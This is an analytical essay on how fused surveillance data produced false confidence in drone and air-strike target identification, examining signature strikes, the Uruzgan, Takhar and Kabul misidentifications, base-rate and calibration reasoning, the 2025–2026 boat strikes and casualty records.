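# False Confidence from Rich Data Fusion in Pattern-of-Life Classification

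## Signature strikes and pattern-of-life analysis

Pattern-of-life analysis means inferring who someone is, or what they do, from their movements, contacts and routines over time. Militaries and intelligence agencies use it to choose targets. A drone crew might film a house for a week while other analysts log which phones meet there and search older records for the same numbers. From this they may conclude that the man who sleeps in the house commands fighters. Data fusion combines several sources into one estimate of what or who something is. Much of its appeal is that sources that agree seem to confirm one another.

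Sometimes the sources agree and the conclusion is still wrong. In several strikes, including the one in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, US forces hit the person or vehicle they had aimed at after long surveillance, but had misidentified the target. The additional data had made them more confident in a mistaken identification. Software now does part of this classification, for instance in Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets with AI. A machine that learns from such data could pick up the same errors or add to them.

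US practice divides drone strikes into two kinds. A personality strike attacks a named individual. A signature strike attacks unidentified people because their behaviour matches a pattern that the attackers think marks combatants. The US government had never made its list of signatures public when Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law released *Living Under Drones* (2012), their report on the campaign in Pakistan. Englund, in *What’s Wrong with “Signature Strikes”?*, adapted from a December 2016 talk, gives two plausible signatures: carrying weapons at a place that terrorists frequent, and communicating with known terrorists. He puts the period of observation at several days.

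*Civilian Casualties and the Struggle for Transparency* (2019), a brief from The Soufan Center, a security think tank, uses "pattern of life" and "signature strike" almost as synonyms. But personality strikes also need pattern-of-life analysis, since somebody has to establish that the man under observation is the one on the target list.

### From named men to unnamed ones

The CIA reportedly carried out its first drone killing in February 2002, near Zhawar Kili, a former mujahedeen base in Afghanistan. The strike killed three men. According to Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law, some reports said the agency mistook one of them for Osama bin Laden, partly because of his height. A Pentagon spokeswoman called the target appropriate and added, "we do not know yet exactly who it was". Later reports suggested that the three were local civilians collecting scrap metal.

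For some years after that, the US mostly targeted men it could name. A strike in Yemen in November 2002 killed Qaed Sinan Harithi, a suspected planner of the attack on the warship USS Cole, and five others in his vehicle. In June 2004 a strike in Pakistan killed the Taliban commander Nek Muhammad. From about 2008, late in George W. Bush's presidency, strikes in Pakistan became more frequent and senior figures made up a smaller share of the dead. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 52 strikes there under Bush and 292 in just over three and a half years under Barack Obama.

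Heller (2013), in *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, classes the vast majority of US drone attacks as signature strikes. His draft abstract, in Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), cites a Reuters figure that only 8% of the 500 "militants" drones killed between 2008 and 2010 were top-tier targets or mid-to-high-level organisers. The figure supports his claim only loosely, because low-ranking fighters can also be individually identified, but it does show how far the campaign had moved from the leaders it first targeted.

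A January 2015 strike offers strong arguments both for and against the method. According to Englund, the US government was not certain whom it was targeting. The strike killed Ahmad al Farouq, a rising al-Qaeda leader, which counted as a considerable success, but it also killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto.

The first Trump administration reportedly allowed strikes on low-level fighters who posed no continuing, imminent threat. Reports of US strikes in Yemen continued through 2025 and into 2026, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, interprets them as a possible covert campaign. For one reported strike, in Abyan province in May 2025, unnamed security and government sources supplied both the death toll of five or six and the claim that all the dead were al-Qaeda members.

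### One identification, step by step

In a hypothetical case, an informant reports that a man who carries money for an armed group uses a certain phone number. The number is a selector, an identifier such as a phone number or SIM card that an agency uses to track a person. Analysts look it up in the metadata, which shows which phones were in contact, when and where, but not what was communicated. The records place the phone in one village at night and show that it has twice called a number on a watch list.

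Errors can already enter at this stage. The informant may have a grudge, or the courier may have sold the phone to a cousin with the SIM still in it. In the second case, everything the analysts know about the number is correct but applies to the cousin. Attaching correct information to the wrong person, phone or place is called misassociation.

A drone now arrives over the village. The phone's signal narrows the search to a few compounds, and the crew picks the one from which a man leaves by motorbike just as the phone begins to move. The camera follows him from then on. Signature strikes depend on this kind of persistent video and on algorithms that separate out individual tracks and networks, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Targeted killings and signature strikes*. Over four days the man visits two houses, loads sacks and sits with other men after dark. An analyst judges that this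 fits a courier, though it would also fit a man who sells fertiliser.

Someone then fuses the material into a target file that lists the tip, the call records, the phone's location and the video on separate lines, so a reader counts four sources. But the analyst who interpreted the sacks had already read the tip, and the drone was over that village only because of the phone. If the tip had been false, the other three lines might have looked much the same.

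Officials told the New York Times that the approval process for named targets included a Pentagon video conference in which more than 100 people debated slides about each suspect, sometimes five or six times before a name went on the list. The president then made the final decision. Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law could not establish what process, if any, governed signature strikes. Even in the process for named targets, 100 reviewers of the same slides can catch a bad inference but not a wrong phone number.

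### What "precise" leaves open

US officials have called drone strikes "surgical", a word that covers three separate questions.

A weapon's precision, meaning whether it hits where the crew aimed it, is usually good but not perfect. The blast of a Hellfire missile reaches 15 to 20 metres, and a software firm alleged in court that the CIA had accepted targeting code with errors of up to 13 metres.

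A missile can hit its aim point precisely even when the object there is not the one the intelligence concerned. In a hypothetical case, it could land within a metre of a motorbike while the tracked phone lay in a house three doors away.

A misidentification occurs when analysts take a civilian person or object for a military one. At Zhawar Kili, the missile seems to have struck the men the CIA was watching, but the CIA was mistaken about who they were.

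A better missile improves only the aim. Better cameras make people easier to track, but they help identify them only to the extent that identity is visible. Video of an accurate strike looks like success regardless of who was hit.

### A legal status that no sensor measures

Under the law of war, an attacker may target combatants, and civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Unlike state soldiers, members of armed groups mostly do not wear uniforms, so the attacker has to decide who belongs, and lawyers disagree about the test. In its 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross counts people as members only if their continuous function is to take a direct part in hostilities, so recruiters, financiers and propagandists remain civilians. US courts and officials have used the wider test of whether a person receives and carries out orders from the group.

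A federal court applied the wider test in 2009 in *Gherebi v. Obama*, a case about detention. The judge wrote that someone whom al-Qaeda had assigned to house or transport its fighters could count as part of the enemy's forces, but a father who sheltered his fighter son out of loyalty could not. The two households look identical from a drone because video doesn't show orders or motives, so analysts use behaviour as a proxy for status. Even ground truth, the real status of a person or object used to check a classification, can depend on whose legal test applies.

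Under the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon added a presumption of civilian status to its law of war manual in 2023. In a talk that UCLA wrote up, Heller questioned whether the US requires enough evidence to rebut the presumption.

Under a counting method that Obama embraced, every military-age male in a strike zone counted as a combatant unless explicit intelligence cleared him after his death. The New York Times disclosed this in a passage quoted in Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012). "Military-age male" is a demographic description with no standing in the law of war, since neither sex nor age makes anyone a combatant. The category is also broad, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes that "fighting-age" males liable to biometric scans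 by soldiers in unsecured parts of Afghanistan ranged from 15 to 70.

Officials defended the method as simple logic, because people in an area of known terrorist activity are probably up to no good. That assumption might be reasonable for a remote training camp but not for a market town. The method also distorts the records used to judge it. If a strike mistakenly kills a farmer who is then recorded as a militant, the error counts as a success, and the targeting appears more accurate than it was.

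### Certainty in words and in numbers

The US military requires positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that a target is lawful, but does not officially define that certainty as a number. If a commander took it to mean an 80 percent chance and judged the odds correctly, about 20 of every 100 strikes at exactly that threshold would be on the wrong target.

Near certainty is the stricter US policy standard for strikes outside active war zones. The Obama administration set it out in 2013, and later administrations changed it several times. It required near certainty both that the target was present and that no civilians would be killed or injured. If near certainty meant a 95% chance that the target was correctly identified, about five in every 100 strikes would target the wrong person.

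An entity classifier is a model that assigns a person, vehicle or site to a category. Suppose one is used to find fighters in a district of 10,000 adults, 100 of whom are fighters. The base rate, the share of the population that belongs to the category, is 1%. If the classifier catches 90 of the fighters and has a false positive rate of 1%, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of people outside the category, it will also flag 99 civilians. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who belong to the category, is then under half, even though its overall accuracy is about 99%.

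Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. If an analyst marks 100 identifications as 90% sure, about 90 of them should be correct. If only 60 are, the confidence was false, however careful the work. "Reasonable" and "near" certainty can't be checked this way unless someone attaches a number to them and finds out who was killed.

### The boat strikes

Since 2 September 2025 the US military has attacked small boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. By 1 December 2026 it had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026). *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) describes the first attack, in which an aircraft sent officers live video of a speedboat with 11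 people aboard and the admiral in command consulted his legal adviser before ordering the strike.

The targeting instructions require "reasonable certainty" that the adult males aboard belong to, or are affiliated with, a group on a secret list, according to *Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh, 2026), which cites the Washington Post. The instructions do not require positive identification of any individual. Isacson and Walsh write for the Washington Office on Latin America, an advocacy group that opposes the strikes. Representative Sara Jacobs told reporters that, according to officials who briefed her, an affiliate could be up to "three hops" from a member, meaning a contact of a contact of a contact. If everyone had 50 contacts and none overlapped, the third hop from one member would reach 125,000 people.

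In December 2025 the Pentagon's press secretary maintained that intelligence "absolutely confirms who these people are". But seven government officials told reporters that the military had admitted in classified briefings that it did not know exactly whom it was killing, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Claims It “Absolutely” Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes* (2025). Both statements could be sincere if "who they are" only means "affiliates". Briefers also conceded that they lacked the evidence to hold or try survivors, according to The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn’t Know Who Exactly It’s Killing* (2025). Some officials in that article guess that protecting secret sources was another reason not to do so.

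The administration rejects the term "signature strike". Torre News' *Trump’s ‘drug boat’ attacks mirror controversial Obama-era tactic* cites the New York Times for Jacobs's account of the administration's reasoning, which is that the strikes rest on more than pattern of life, even though officials do not know every person aboard. Many of the strikes still meet the definition above. The first may not, because officials claimed to know the names of all 11 people aboard. But they classed only one as a member of a listed group and the other ten as affiliates. The admiral briefing lawmakers said "They could be" when asked whether some of the 11 might have been victims of human trafficking.

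A secret Justice Department opinion avoids the question of identity by treating the drugs as the lawful target, on the ground that they fund the cartels' war. Yet Senator Tim Kaine revealed in June 2026 that evidence of drugs on board is not one of the three targeting criteria. Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that human rights law applies rather than the law of war. In that case, even correctly identifying someone as a smuggler would not justify killing them.

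Coast Guard boardings give some indication of how good the underlying intelligence is. Over 13 months in 2024 and 2025, the Coast Guard found no contraband on about one in five of the vessels it stopped on suspicion, a positive predictive value of roughly 80%. Commanders may require stronger evidence for a missile strike than for a boarding, and some crews may have thrown their cargo overboard before they were boarded. Nobody has published evidence on either point.

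### How each kind of evidence gets at the truth

A missile strike usually destroys the evidence needed to check whether the suspicion was right, whereas a boarding party can find out. Sources on false confidence differ mainly in how they make up for this missing evidence.

Investigators of single strikes reconstruct what happened from relatives' accounts, logs and video. They can show how an error happened, but they choose cases that already look wrong, so their findings cannot establish an error rate. Casualty records cover thousands of strikes and could provide a rate if the people compiling them agreed on who was a civilian, but they do not. For Iraq and Syria from 2014 to early 2019, the outside count of civilian casualties that The Soufan Center cites is six times the Pentagon's.

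In experiments on human judgement, researchers know the right answer in advance, so they can measure how extra information affects confidence, but their volunteers aren't making lethal decisions. Probability theory shows how much confidence should rise for a given overlap between sources, but measuring the overlap between real sources requires data.

Leaked slides on SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program that scored phone users as possible couriers, give error rates for a working classifier, but the test included very few known couriers. Machine learning researchers can repeat a test thousands of times, but they use substitute data, so their results are subject to distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it processes in use. Reports on AI systems in use describe actual practice most directly, though most rely on anonymous officials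 and few include an error rate that an outsider could check.

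## Investigations of single strikes

Few strikes leave enough records for outsiders to trace how a wrong identification developed. Three that do are the strikes in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province in February 2010, Takhar province in September 2010 and Kabul in August 2021. In each, US forces killed people they had tracked for hours or months and mistaken for someone else. In a fourth strike, in Pakistan in January 2015, the CIA correctly identified a compound that al-Qaeda was using but did not know that the group was also holding two hostages there.

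### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

A US Special Forces team landed before dawn near Khod, a village where it expected to find a Taliban bomb factory. The village looked deserted, and the team intercepted Taliban radio calls for fighters to gather and attack. A few miles to the north, the crew of an AC-130 gunship spotted three vehicles driving south.

The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic minority that the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together at night for safety. In *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, Holder (2021) uses the official transcript of the radio traffic and of conversation in the Predator's control room in Nevada to trace how the Americans interpreted them. Within a minute of the gunship's first report, the air controller on the ground, who relayed messages between the aircraft and the team's commander, called the vehicles "bad" and said the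 team would have to work on getting enough to engage. The vehicles' only link to the intercepted calls was that they were in the same area.

*Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) describes the more than four hours of watching as an attempt to decide whether the convoy was friend or foe. Holder argues from the same transcript that the people on the radio had settled that question at the start and spent the time collecting the evidence that the rules of engagement required. Those rules allowed a strike in self-defence against "hostile intent", a threat of imminent force, and under a 2005 US definition "imminent" did not have to mean immediate. So the crew looked for weapons, men of fighting age and signs that the vehicles were manoeuvring to attack.

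The crew found reasons to believe the men were armed even when they saw no weapons. When the Predator's infrared camera showed cold spots on the men's chests, the pilot explained that Afghans had taken to wrapping their weapons in their clothes so that nobody could identify them. When men later got out without rifles, the crew supposed they had left them in the vehicles. The crew also speculated that a dismantled mortar might be under the seats. Over the morning they counted three rifles, and the screeners, Air Force image analysts watching the same video in Florida, agreed, but there were no weapons in the wreckage.

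The screeners agreed much less about the passengers. At 5.36 they typed that they could see at least one child, and then two. The pilot asked angrily why they were so quick to report children but not a rifle, and told the controller that there were two "possible" children. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a Geographical Imaginations essay that cites the 2,000-page US investigation file page by page, notes that the screeners' messages had no such qualifier when a sergeant read them into the record, though the sergeant insisted that everything had been only "possible" before the strike.

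Two hours later the pilot reported 21 military-aged males, no females and two possible children. The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed they were about 12, the pilot relayed "early teens", and the controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. None of the children had a weapon. Holder argues that the crew's wording changed in those two minutes while the image on the screen did not, and that the new wording removed an obstacle to the strike. The report of no females was also wrong. One survivor said that men and women had both got out to pray at dawn. The crew had taken that stop as a sign of the Taliban.

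The phrase "military-aged male" did not appear in the rules of engagement. The controller told investigators that it could apply to a boy of 13. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US inquiry, recommended banning the phrase because it implied that all adult men were combatants. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, agreed. The journalist Nick Turse found it still in use in 2013.

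The belief that the vehicles were flanking the troops took hold in much the same way. The Predator pilot had overheard the gunship crew and the controller talk of tactical manoeuvring, and he reported "definite tactical movement" within minutes of arriving. Shortly before 7.00 two F-15 jets flew overhead and the vehicles turned west, away from the village. The controller thought they were either circling round to attack or trying to avoid a fight. In Florida the screeners tracked the convoy on a digital map and saw it pass every road that would have brought it back. They sent the Predator crew a message that the vehicles were too far from the troops to be flanking them, but nobody passed it to the controller.

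The pilot later defended this as "the most conservative call", since it kept the soldiers on the ground safe. His defence conflates estimating where the vehicles were going with deciding how much risk to accept for the troops. That decision belonged to the ground commander, who needed the best available estimate to make it. He received one that already had caution built in, and he was not told so.

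Reports grew more definite as they moved between units. At 5.36 an officer at the Special Forces operations centre in Kandahar logged a report that the drone had positively identified 43 to 55 people carrying weapons, although the Predator crew had mentioned one possible rifle. The ground commander asked for helicopters as a precaution, but by the time the request reached the aircrews it had become an emergency call from troops in contact with the enemy. The lieutenant leading the helicopters radioed that he was responding to trucks with heavy weapons and 35 to 50 Taliban, although nobody had seen a heavy weapon.

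Some people doubted the story before the strike. Captain Brad Cowan, the military lawyer at Kandahar, asked how far the convoy was from the team and learned that it was 12.8 km away, up from about 5.5 km at first. He advised against a strike because he saw neither a hostile act nor hostile intent, and because rifles proved nothing in a country where, as he put it, everybody has one. The officers with him agreed to have other helicopters stop and search the convoy. Cowan also told investigators, inconsistently, that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat throughout.

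The ground commander did not know about that plan. He had new intercepts about fighters linking up, and he heard that women and children were leaving nearby villages, which he took as the usual sign of a coming attack. He thought the convoy could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, but one of the helicopter pilots estimated about three hours. Meanwhile, a colonel at the headquarters above Kandahar had pressed for a strike because he believed the vehicles were approaching the village. He had not looked at a map, and an icon on the video he was watching showed them heading south-west. At 8.46 two Kiowa helicopters destroyed all three vehicles. Their crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children.

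Village elders counted 23 dead, and US investigators counted 15 or 16. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) blames the Predator crew for inaccurate reporting and the command posts for failing to analyse the situation, but credits the ground commander with "tactical patience". McHale concluded that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force, and he called their reporting unprofessional, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*. The command posts also took 12 hours to report the likely civilian deaths. McChrystal reprimanded four officers and admonished two. The US Air Force (2010) found wider faults, in communication, experience and decisions on the ground and in the air. The file supports this, since the best evidence against the strike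 was in Florida and Kandahar and did not reach the man who ordered it.

### Takhar, 2 September 2010

NATO announced that its strike in Takhar had killed its target, Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of the province and, it alleged, a member of the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan. Afghan officials, including the provincial governor and President Hamid Karzai, almost immediately said that the bombs had hit an election campaign convoy. The strike killed ten people. *The Takhar attack* (Clark, 2011) identified the man NATO called Amin as Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. Clark interviewed survivors, police, Afghan officials and, unusually, senior officers of the Special Forces unit that had carried out the attack.

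*Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (emptywheel, 2011) quotes passages of Clark's work that give the unit's own account, in which the trail began with a detainee in US custody. His information led the analysts to a relative, Amin, who really was a Taliban official. They mapped a cluster of contacts from Amin's phone, and one of the numbers he called was in Kabul. At some point the analysts came to believe that Amin had taken over the SIM card for that number. The man now using it called himself Zabet Amanullah, and they decided that this was Amin's alias.

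The phone and the name were Amanullah's own. This is a nearly pure case of misassociation. Once the analysts had assigned the SIM card to Amin, every later observation of Amanullah went into Amin's file. Amanullah's contacts with Taliban figures would have looked like Amin's, and his journey to Takhar would have looked like Amin returning to his province.

When Clark pressed the officers about the real Amanullah, they answered that they had been "targeting the telephones" and not tracking a name. They called the technical evidence that the two men were one person irrefutable. But the analysts never looked into Amanullah's biography, which could have refuted it. He was a well-known local figure who had fought on several sides, survived prison and torture, and once worked in human rights, and he had been living openly in Kabul. Clark's account in Daily Kos' *A Targeted Killing* adds that the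 unit had not heard of Qazi Kabir, a former governor of Takhar and the local strongman whom Amanullah was campaigning against.

The phone data may also have contained evidence against the analysts' belief that Amin and Amanullah were the same man. Amin, whom a researcher found alive in Pakistan and interviewed, said that he and Amanullah had spoken by phone about two days before the attack. The analysts could have seen that call if they were still monitoring Amin's real number, but nobody has shown that they were.

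NATO never accepted the correction. *Murky Identities and Ties Hinder NATO's Hunt for Afghan Insurgents, Report Says* (2011) quotes its reply that "multiple forms of intelligence" confirmed the target after nearly six months of tracking, including confirmation from a family member. The spokesman added that other intelligence showed Amin had served as a shadow governor. That was true, as Clark agreed, but it has no bearing on who was in the car. The family member's evidence would matter much more if the relative had identified the man in the convoy than if the relative had only described Amin's role, and NATO did not make clear which it was. The length of the tracking doesn't help either, because if the SIM card was wrongly attributed to Amin early on, the six months of surveillance gathered facts about Amanullah.

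Clark blames reliance on phone intelligence with almost no support from human sources. She considers the evidence of the mistake overwhelming, and an interview with the supposedly dead man seems hard to outweigh without proof that he was an impostor.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days before this strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and many more Afghans at Kabul airport, and President Joe Biden was warning that another attack was likely. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, told reporters in September 2021 that his staff had more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, and that a recurring element was the attackers' planned use of a white Toyota Corolla. His staff were watching a compound that they believed planners from the Islamic State's Afghan branch were using. When a white Corolla stopped there on the morning of the strike,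 they followed it for about eight hours with as many as six Reaper drones.

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, whom The Express Tribune describes as an electrical engineer for Nutrition and Education International, an aid group based in California. He was running errands for his employer. The analysts saw him pick up a laptop bag and inferred that it was a bomb. They also saw men load heavy containers into the car and inferred that they held explosives. New York Times reporters later established from the aid group's security cameras that he had been filling containers with water to take home. As he pulled into his courtyard, children ran out to the car. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

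The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* reports that Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force Inspector General, reviewed the strike and blamed "confirmation bias and communications breakdowns". He also disclosed that US forces had never found the Corolla they should have been following. Some of the 60 pieces of intelligence may therefore have been correct but referred to that other car.

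A white Corolla is a poor clue in Kabul, where it may be the most common vehicle on the road. If the city had 5,000 of them and the tip was accurate, the colour and model alone would give any one car a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the right one. The stop at the suspect compound raised those odds, so the identification depended on the intelligence about the building. Six drones could follow the car from there without losing it, but their footage could not show whether that intelligence was correct.

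The footage showed one contrary sign before the launch. Said told reporters that a child was visible two minutes beforehand, but that it was not obvious and a viewer would have had to be looking for it. The people in the strike cell expected a car bomb and were not looking for a child.

The New York Times sued to obtain Central Command's own investigation of the strike and in January 2023 reported on the 66 partly redacted pages it received. Analysts had judged from the size and careful handling of a package that it held explosives, and they had taken the driver's erratic route as an attempt to evade surveillance. Within minutes of the launch they noted that the strike might have killed civilians, and within three hours they had assessed that at least three children were dead. Officials nevertheless called the strike "righteous" and cited a second explosion as proof that the car had carried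 a bomb, although nobody had observed anything that distinguished a bomb from a burning car. Reporters who visited the courtyard found no sign of a large second blast. The walls were still standing, and a nearby gate had only a dent. The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, 19 days after the strike.

### Pakistan, January 2015

Al-Qaeda had held Warren Weinstein, an American aid contractor, since 2011, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker, since 2012. When Barack Obama announced their deaths in April 2015, he said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had led the government to believe that the compound where they died belonged to al-Qaeda and that no civilians were present. American newspapers, citing officials, reported that observers had counted four men before the strike and saw six bodies removed from the rubble afterwards.

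The CIA identified the site correctly and did not misread anything it saw, but it missed people whose captors had good reason to keep them indoors and out of sight. The US standard at the time was near certainty that no civilians would die, and that certainty depended on how likely the cameras were to see the captives.

Residents of an ordinary house come and go, so a week of video without women or children is good evidence that none live there. Hostages under guard never come out. The probability of not seeing them is close to 100% whether or not they are inside, so more hours of video add almost no information. If one al-Qaeda compound in 50 held a hostage, the risk would still be close to 2% after any amount of aerial surveillance that showed no sign of one. Better evidence that al-Qaeda was using the building would, if anything, have raised the risk, because al-Qaeda was holding the hostages.

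Obama took responsibility and said that an initial assessment had found the operation fully consistent with the government's guidelines. His administration promised a review but released nothing comparable to McHale's file, so most of what the public knows about the surveillance comes from Obama's statement and from unnamed officials.

### How the mistakes took hold

Much of the intelligence behind the three misidentifications may well have been sound. The Taliban were talking about gathering fighters around Khod, Amin was a Taliban official, and the Islamic State had just bombed Kabul airport. In each case, somebody linked this information to the wrong vehicles, phone or car, most clearly in Takhar. More surveillance does little to correct this error, because analysts spend the additional hours watching whatever they have already chosen.

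After that, ordinary behaviour seemed to confirm the choice. Said calls this confirmation bias, and laboratory studies describe the same tendency. The Predator crew took the convoy's dawn prayer as practically conclusive, but an observation favours one explanation only if it would be less likely under the other. If 99% of Taliban convoys and 95% of other Afghan travellers would stop for dawn prayer, seeing the prayer should multiply the odds that the convoy is Taliban by only 1.04. Ten independent signs of that quality would raise the odds by only about half.

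Many of the apparent confirmations also came from the same source. The commander of the AC-130 told McHale that he would not have considered the vehicles a threat without one piece of information, which is redacted in the released file but was probably the radio intercepts. His crew discussed tactical manoeuvring with the controller. The Predator pilot heard them and said the same thing to the controller, whose account then shaped what the helicopter crews expected to find. Someone at the end of that chain would have heard four parties agree, though the agreement rested on one inference from one set of intercepts. In Kabul, all six drones were watching the same car. The people involved in these cases do not seem to have asked how much a repeated source should add to their confidence, which is a question for probability theory.

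The screeners in Florida came closest to an independent check in any of the four cases. They had a map that the crew was not using and no direct contact with the commander whose fears had set the tone. They were right about the children and the route, though they also agreed that there were rifles when there were none. Only the Predator crew could pass these two correct findings on, and it softened one and withheld the other. The pilot was using the screeners to second his own judgement, and at one point he predicted that he would make a radio call, look over at the chat window and find that they had said the same thing.

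The Uruzgan and Pakistan strikes involved opposite errors about things that nobody saw. In Uruzgan the crew saw hardly any weapons and concluded that the men were hiding them. Since a visible rifle would also have counted against the passengers, nothing the camera showed about weapons could have counted in their favour. In Pakistan the absence of hostages on video counted as evidence that there were none. In both cases the question was how likely the sensor was to detect the weapons or hostages if they were there. Loose clothing can hide a rifle, so the crew had some reason not to treat the lack of visible weapons as proof of innocence, but it was not evidence of guilt either. Something similar happened in Takhar, where the man on the phone gave a different name from the one the analysts expected and they took this as a sign of an alias.

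Holder's explanation competes to some extent with confirmation bias. On his account, the crew's professional task was to satisfy the rules, and they had no interest in facts that did not bear on them. The two explanations call for different remedies, because training people to notice their biases will not do much if their job rewards them for finding a weapon but not for finding a farmer. One screener told McHale that the crew's desire to engage targets got in the way of their assessments, which supports Holder. However, the crew's explanations sound sincere in the transcript, and Holder himself does not think that they knowingly disguised civilians as fighters. He is also working from one incident and concedes that he has no comparable transcript.

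### Hindsight and selection

Investigators studied these strikes closely because they went wrong. The strikes also came to light because of who the victims were or where they died. In Takhar, a parliamentary candidate in the convoy survived and could say who had been with him, and in Kabul, foreign reporters reached the courtyard. The 2015 victims were Western hostages whose governments were looking for them. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, told The Intercept that there had probably been 350 to 400 such strikes in Pakistan for which outsiders have no documents.

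Cases selected because they failed cannot quite show which habits cause failure. Crews who correctly identify Taliban convoys may also joke about prayer and overrule the screeners. If so, these habits would look damning in a failed strike and go unnoticed in a successful one, and finding out would require reading transcripts of both. The US has released very few transcripts of any kind. Said called the Kabul strike unique among thousands, but the others are not open to the same inspection.

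Outside critics of strikes can also be wrong. Nadir Nadiry of the Afghan Independent Human Rights Commission, quoted in the same news report as NATO's defence of the Takhar strike, recalled confronting NATO about victims who seemed innocent, then seeing information that showed he had been naive. He thought that by then most strikes hit the right person.

Hindsight is a fair objection to some of the criticism. An investigator who knows that a child is in the Kabul footage will find it more easily than an analyst seeing the video for the first time. The objection is weaker in Uruzgan, where, before the helicopters fired, the screeners reported the children, the lawyer found no hostile intent and the map showed the convoy leaving. To learn who Zabet Amanullah was, the officers in Takhar would have needed to ask somebody in the provincial government.

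### The official defence

The military's main answer is that its people made honest errors. Said called the Kabul strike an honest mistake, found no violation of the law of war and did not recommend criminal discipline. He thought the strike cell's conclusion was wrong but not unreasonable given its information. There is good evidence in all three misidentifications that the people involved were sincere. Nobody who has studied the records closely, including Holder and Clark, has argued that they knew they were aiming at civilians. But their sincerity is not evidence that the method is sound, because people with false confidence are sincere by definition.

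Time pressure is a better excuse for some of these strikes than for others. In Kabul the staff feared a bomb attack within hours. Zenko thinks this fear primed everybody to look for a bomb, and that operators in other strikes have had more time to establish a pattern of life. Longer surveillance might not have helped, though, since the Takhar analysts had nearly six months. In Uruzgan the convoy was driving away, and the officers at Kandahar believed they had time to stop and search it. The ground commander lacked a reliable estimate of how much time he had.

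The claim that the conduct was lawful is probably the strongest part of the defence, partly because the legal standard allows for error. Positive identification requires reasonable certainty, which investigators judge by what the attackers knew at the time. McHale's team found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement in Uruzgan, although McHale thought the strike went against the intent of McChrystal's orders to reduce civilian harm. Holder objects that the crew had shaped the information on which everyone later judged them. If the pilot changes "child" to "possible child", a reviewer who asks whether the commander acted reasonably on what he heard will tend to find that he did.

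Clark raises a further legal problem that would remain even if the man in the convoy had been Amin. Nobody had identified the other passengers as fighters, and she asks whether US forces were treating people as combatants because they were travelling with a listed target. She also asks whether US forces had quietly made it harder for a wounded target to count as out of the fight and protected from attack.

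The remedies deal mainly with how people reason and communicate. McChrystal ordered tougher training scenarios and standard terminology. Said recommended measures against confirmation bias among those deciding on strikes, better communication between units and a review of pre-strike procedures. He also suggested to reporters that someone should be assigned to challenge the prevailing view. According to Zenko, investigators have made such recommendations many times after similar incidents. A designated sceptic might well have noticed the child in Kabul, or asked why nobody was listening to the analysts in Florida. In Takhar, the phone records were accurate but the SIM card was filed under the wrong man, so a sceptic could have caught the error only by finding out from other sources who owned the phone.

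## Casualty records

Investigations of single strikes show how an identification goes wrong, but not how often. Estimating a rate requires counting the strikes where the identification was correct too, and knowing who died in all of them. Analysts and journalists have tried this for Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen, Iraq and Syria, but most of them counted strikes that killed civilians, not mistaken identifications. The two counts differ because a missile aimed correctly at a commander can also kill the family next door.

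### Drones and manned aircraft

Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a non-profit that does defence research for the US Navy and Marine Corps, among others, had access to classified records from Afghanistan. In a study for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, he found that a drone engagement was ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as one by a manned aircraft. *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (Geographical Imaginations, 2013) reports that his data ran from mid-2010 to mid-2011, after General McChrystal had announced measures to reduce civilian casualties from the air. When the article was published, the military had released only a summary of the study.

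In a message quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, Lewis explained that an engagement is any use of force against a target, and an incident is an engagement that causes civilian casualties. Incidents harmed about the same number of people whether they involved drones or manned aircraft, but drone engagements became incidents far more often. Manned aircraft could still have harmed more people in total if they carried out many more engagements. For example, if manned aircraft carried out 5,000 engagements and harmed civilians in 1% of them, while drones carried out 300 and harmed civilians in 10%, manned aircraft would have caused 50 incidents and drones 30.

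Drones can watch a target for much longer than jets can, and their defenders had argued that this should lead to fewer mistakes. Lewis's finding is strong evidence against treating the aircraft itself as a safeguard, but much weaker evidence that watching for longer causes mistakes, because drones and jets probably did different work. When troops under fire call in a jet, the shooting helps identify the enemy, whereas a drone crew often has only behaviour to go on. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, warn that casualty rates depend on the terrain, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation, so a higher rate does not necessarily reflect badly on the force. Lewis did not expect the same ratio to recur elsewhere, though he thought the risk factors would persist unless somebody dealt with them.

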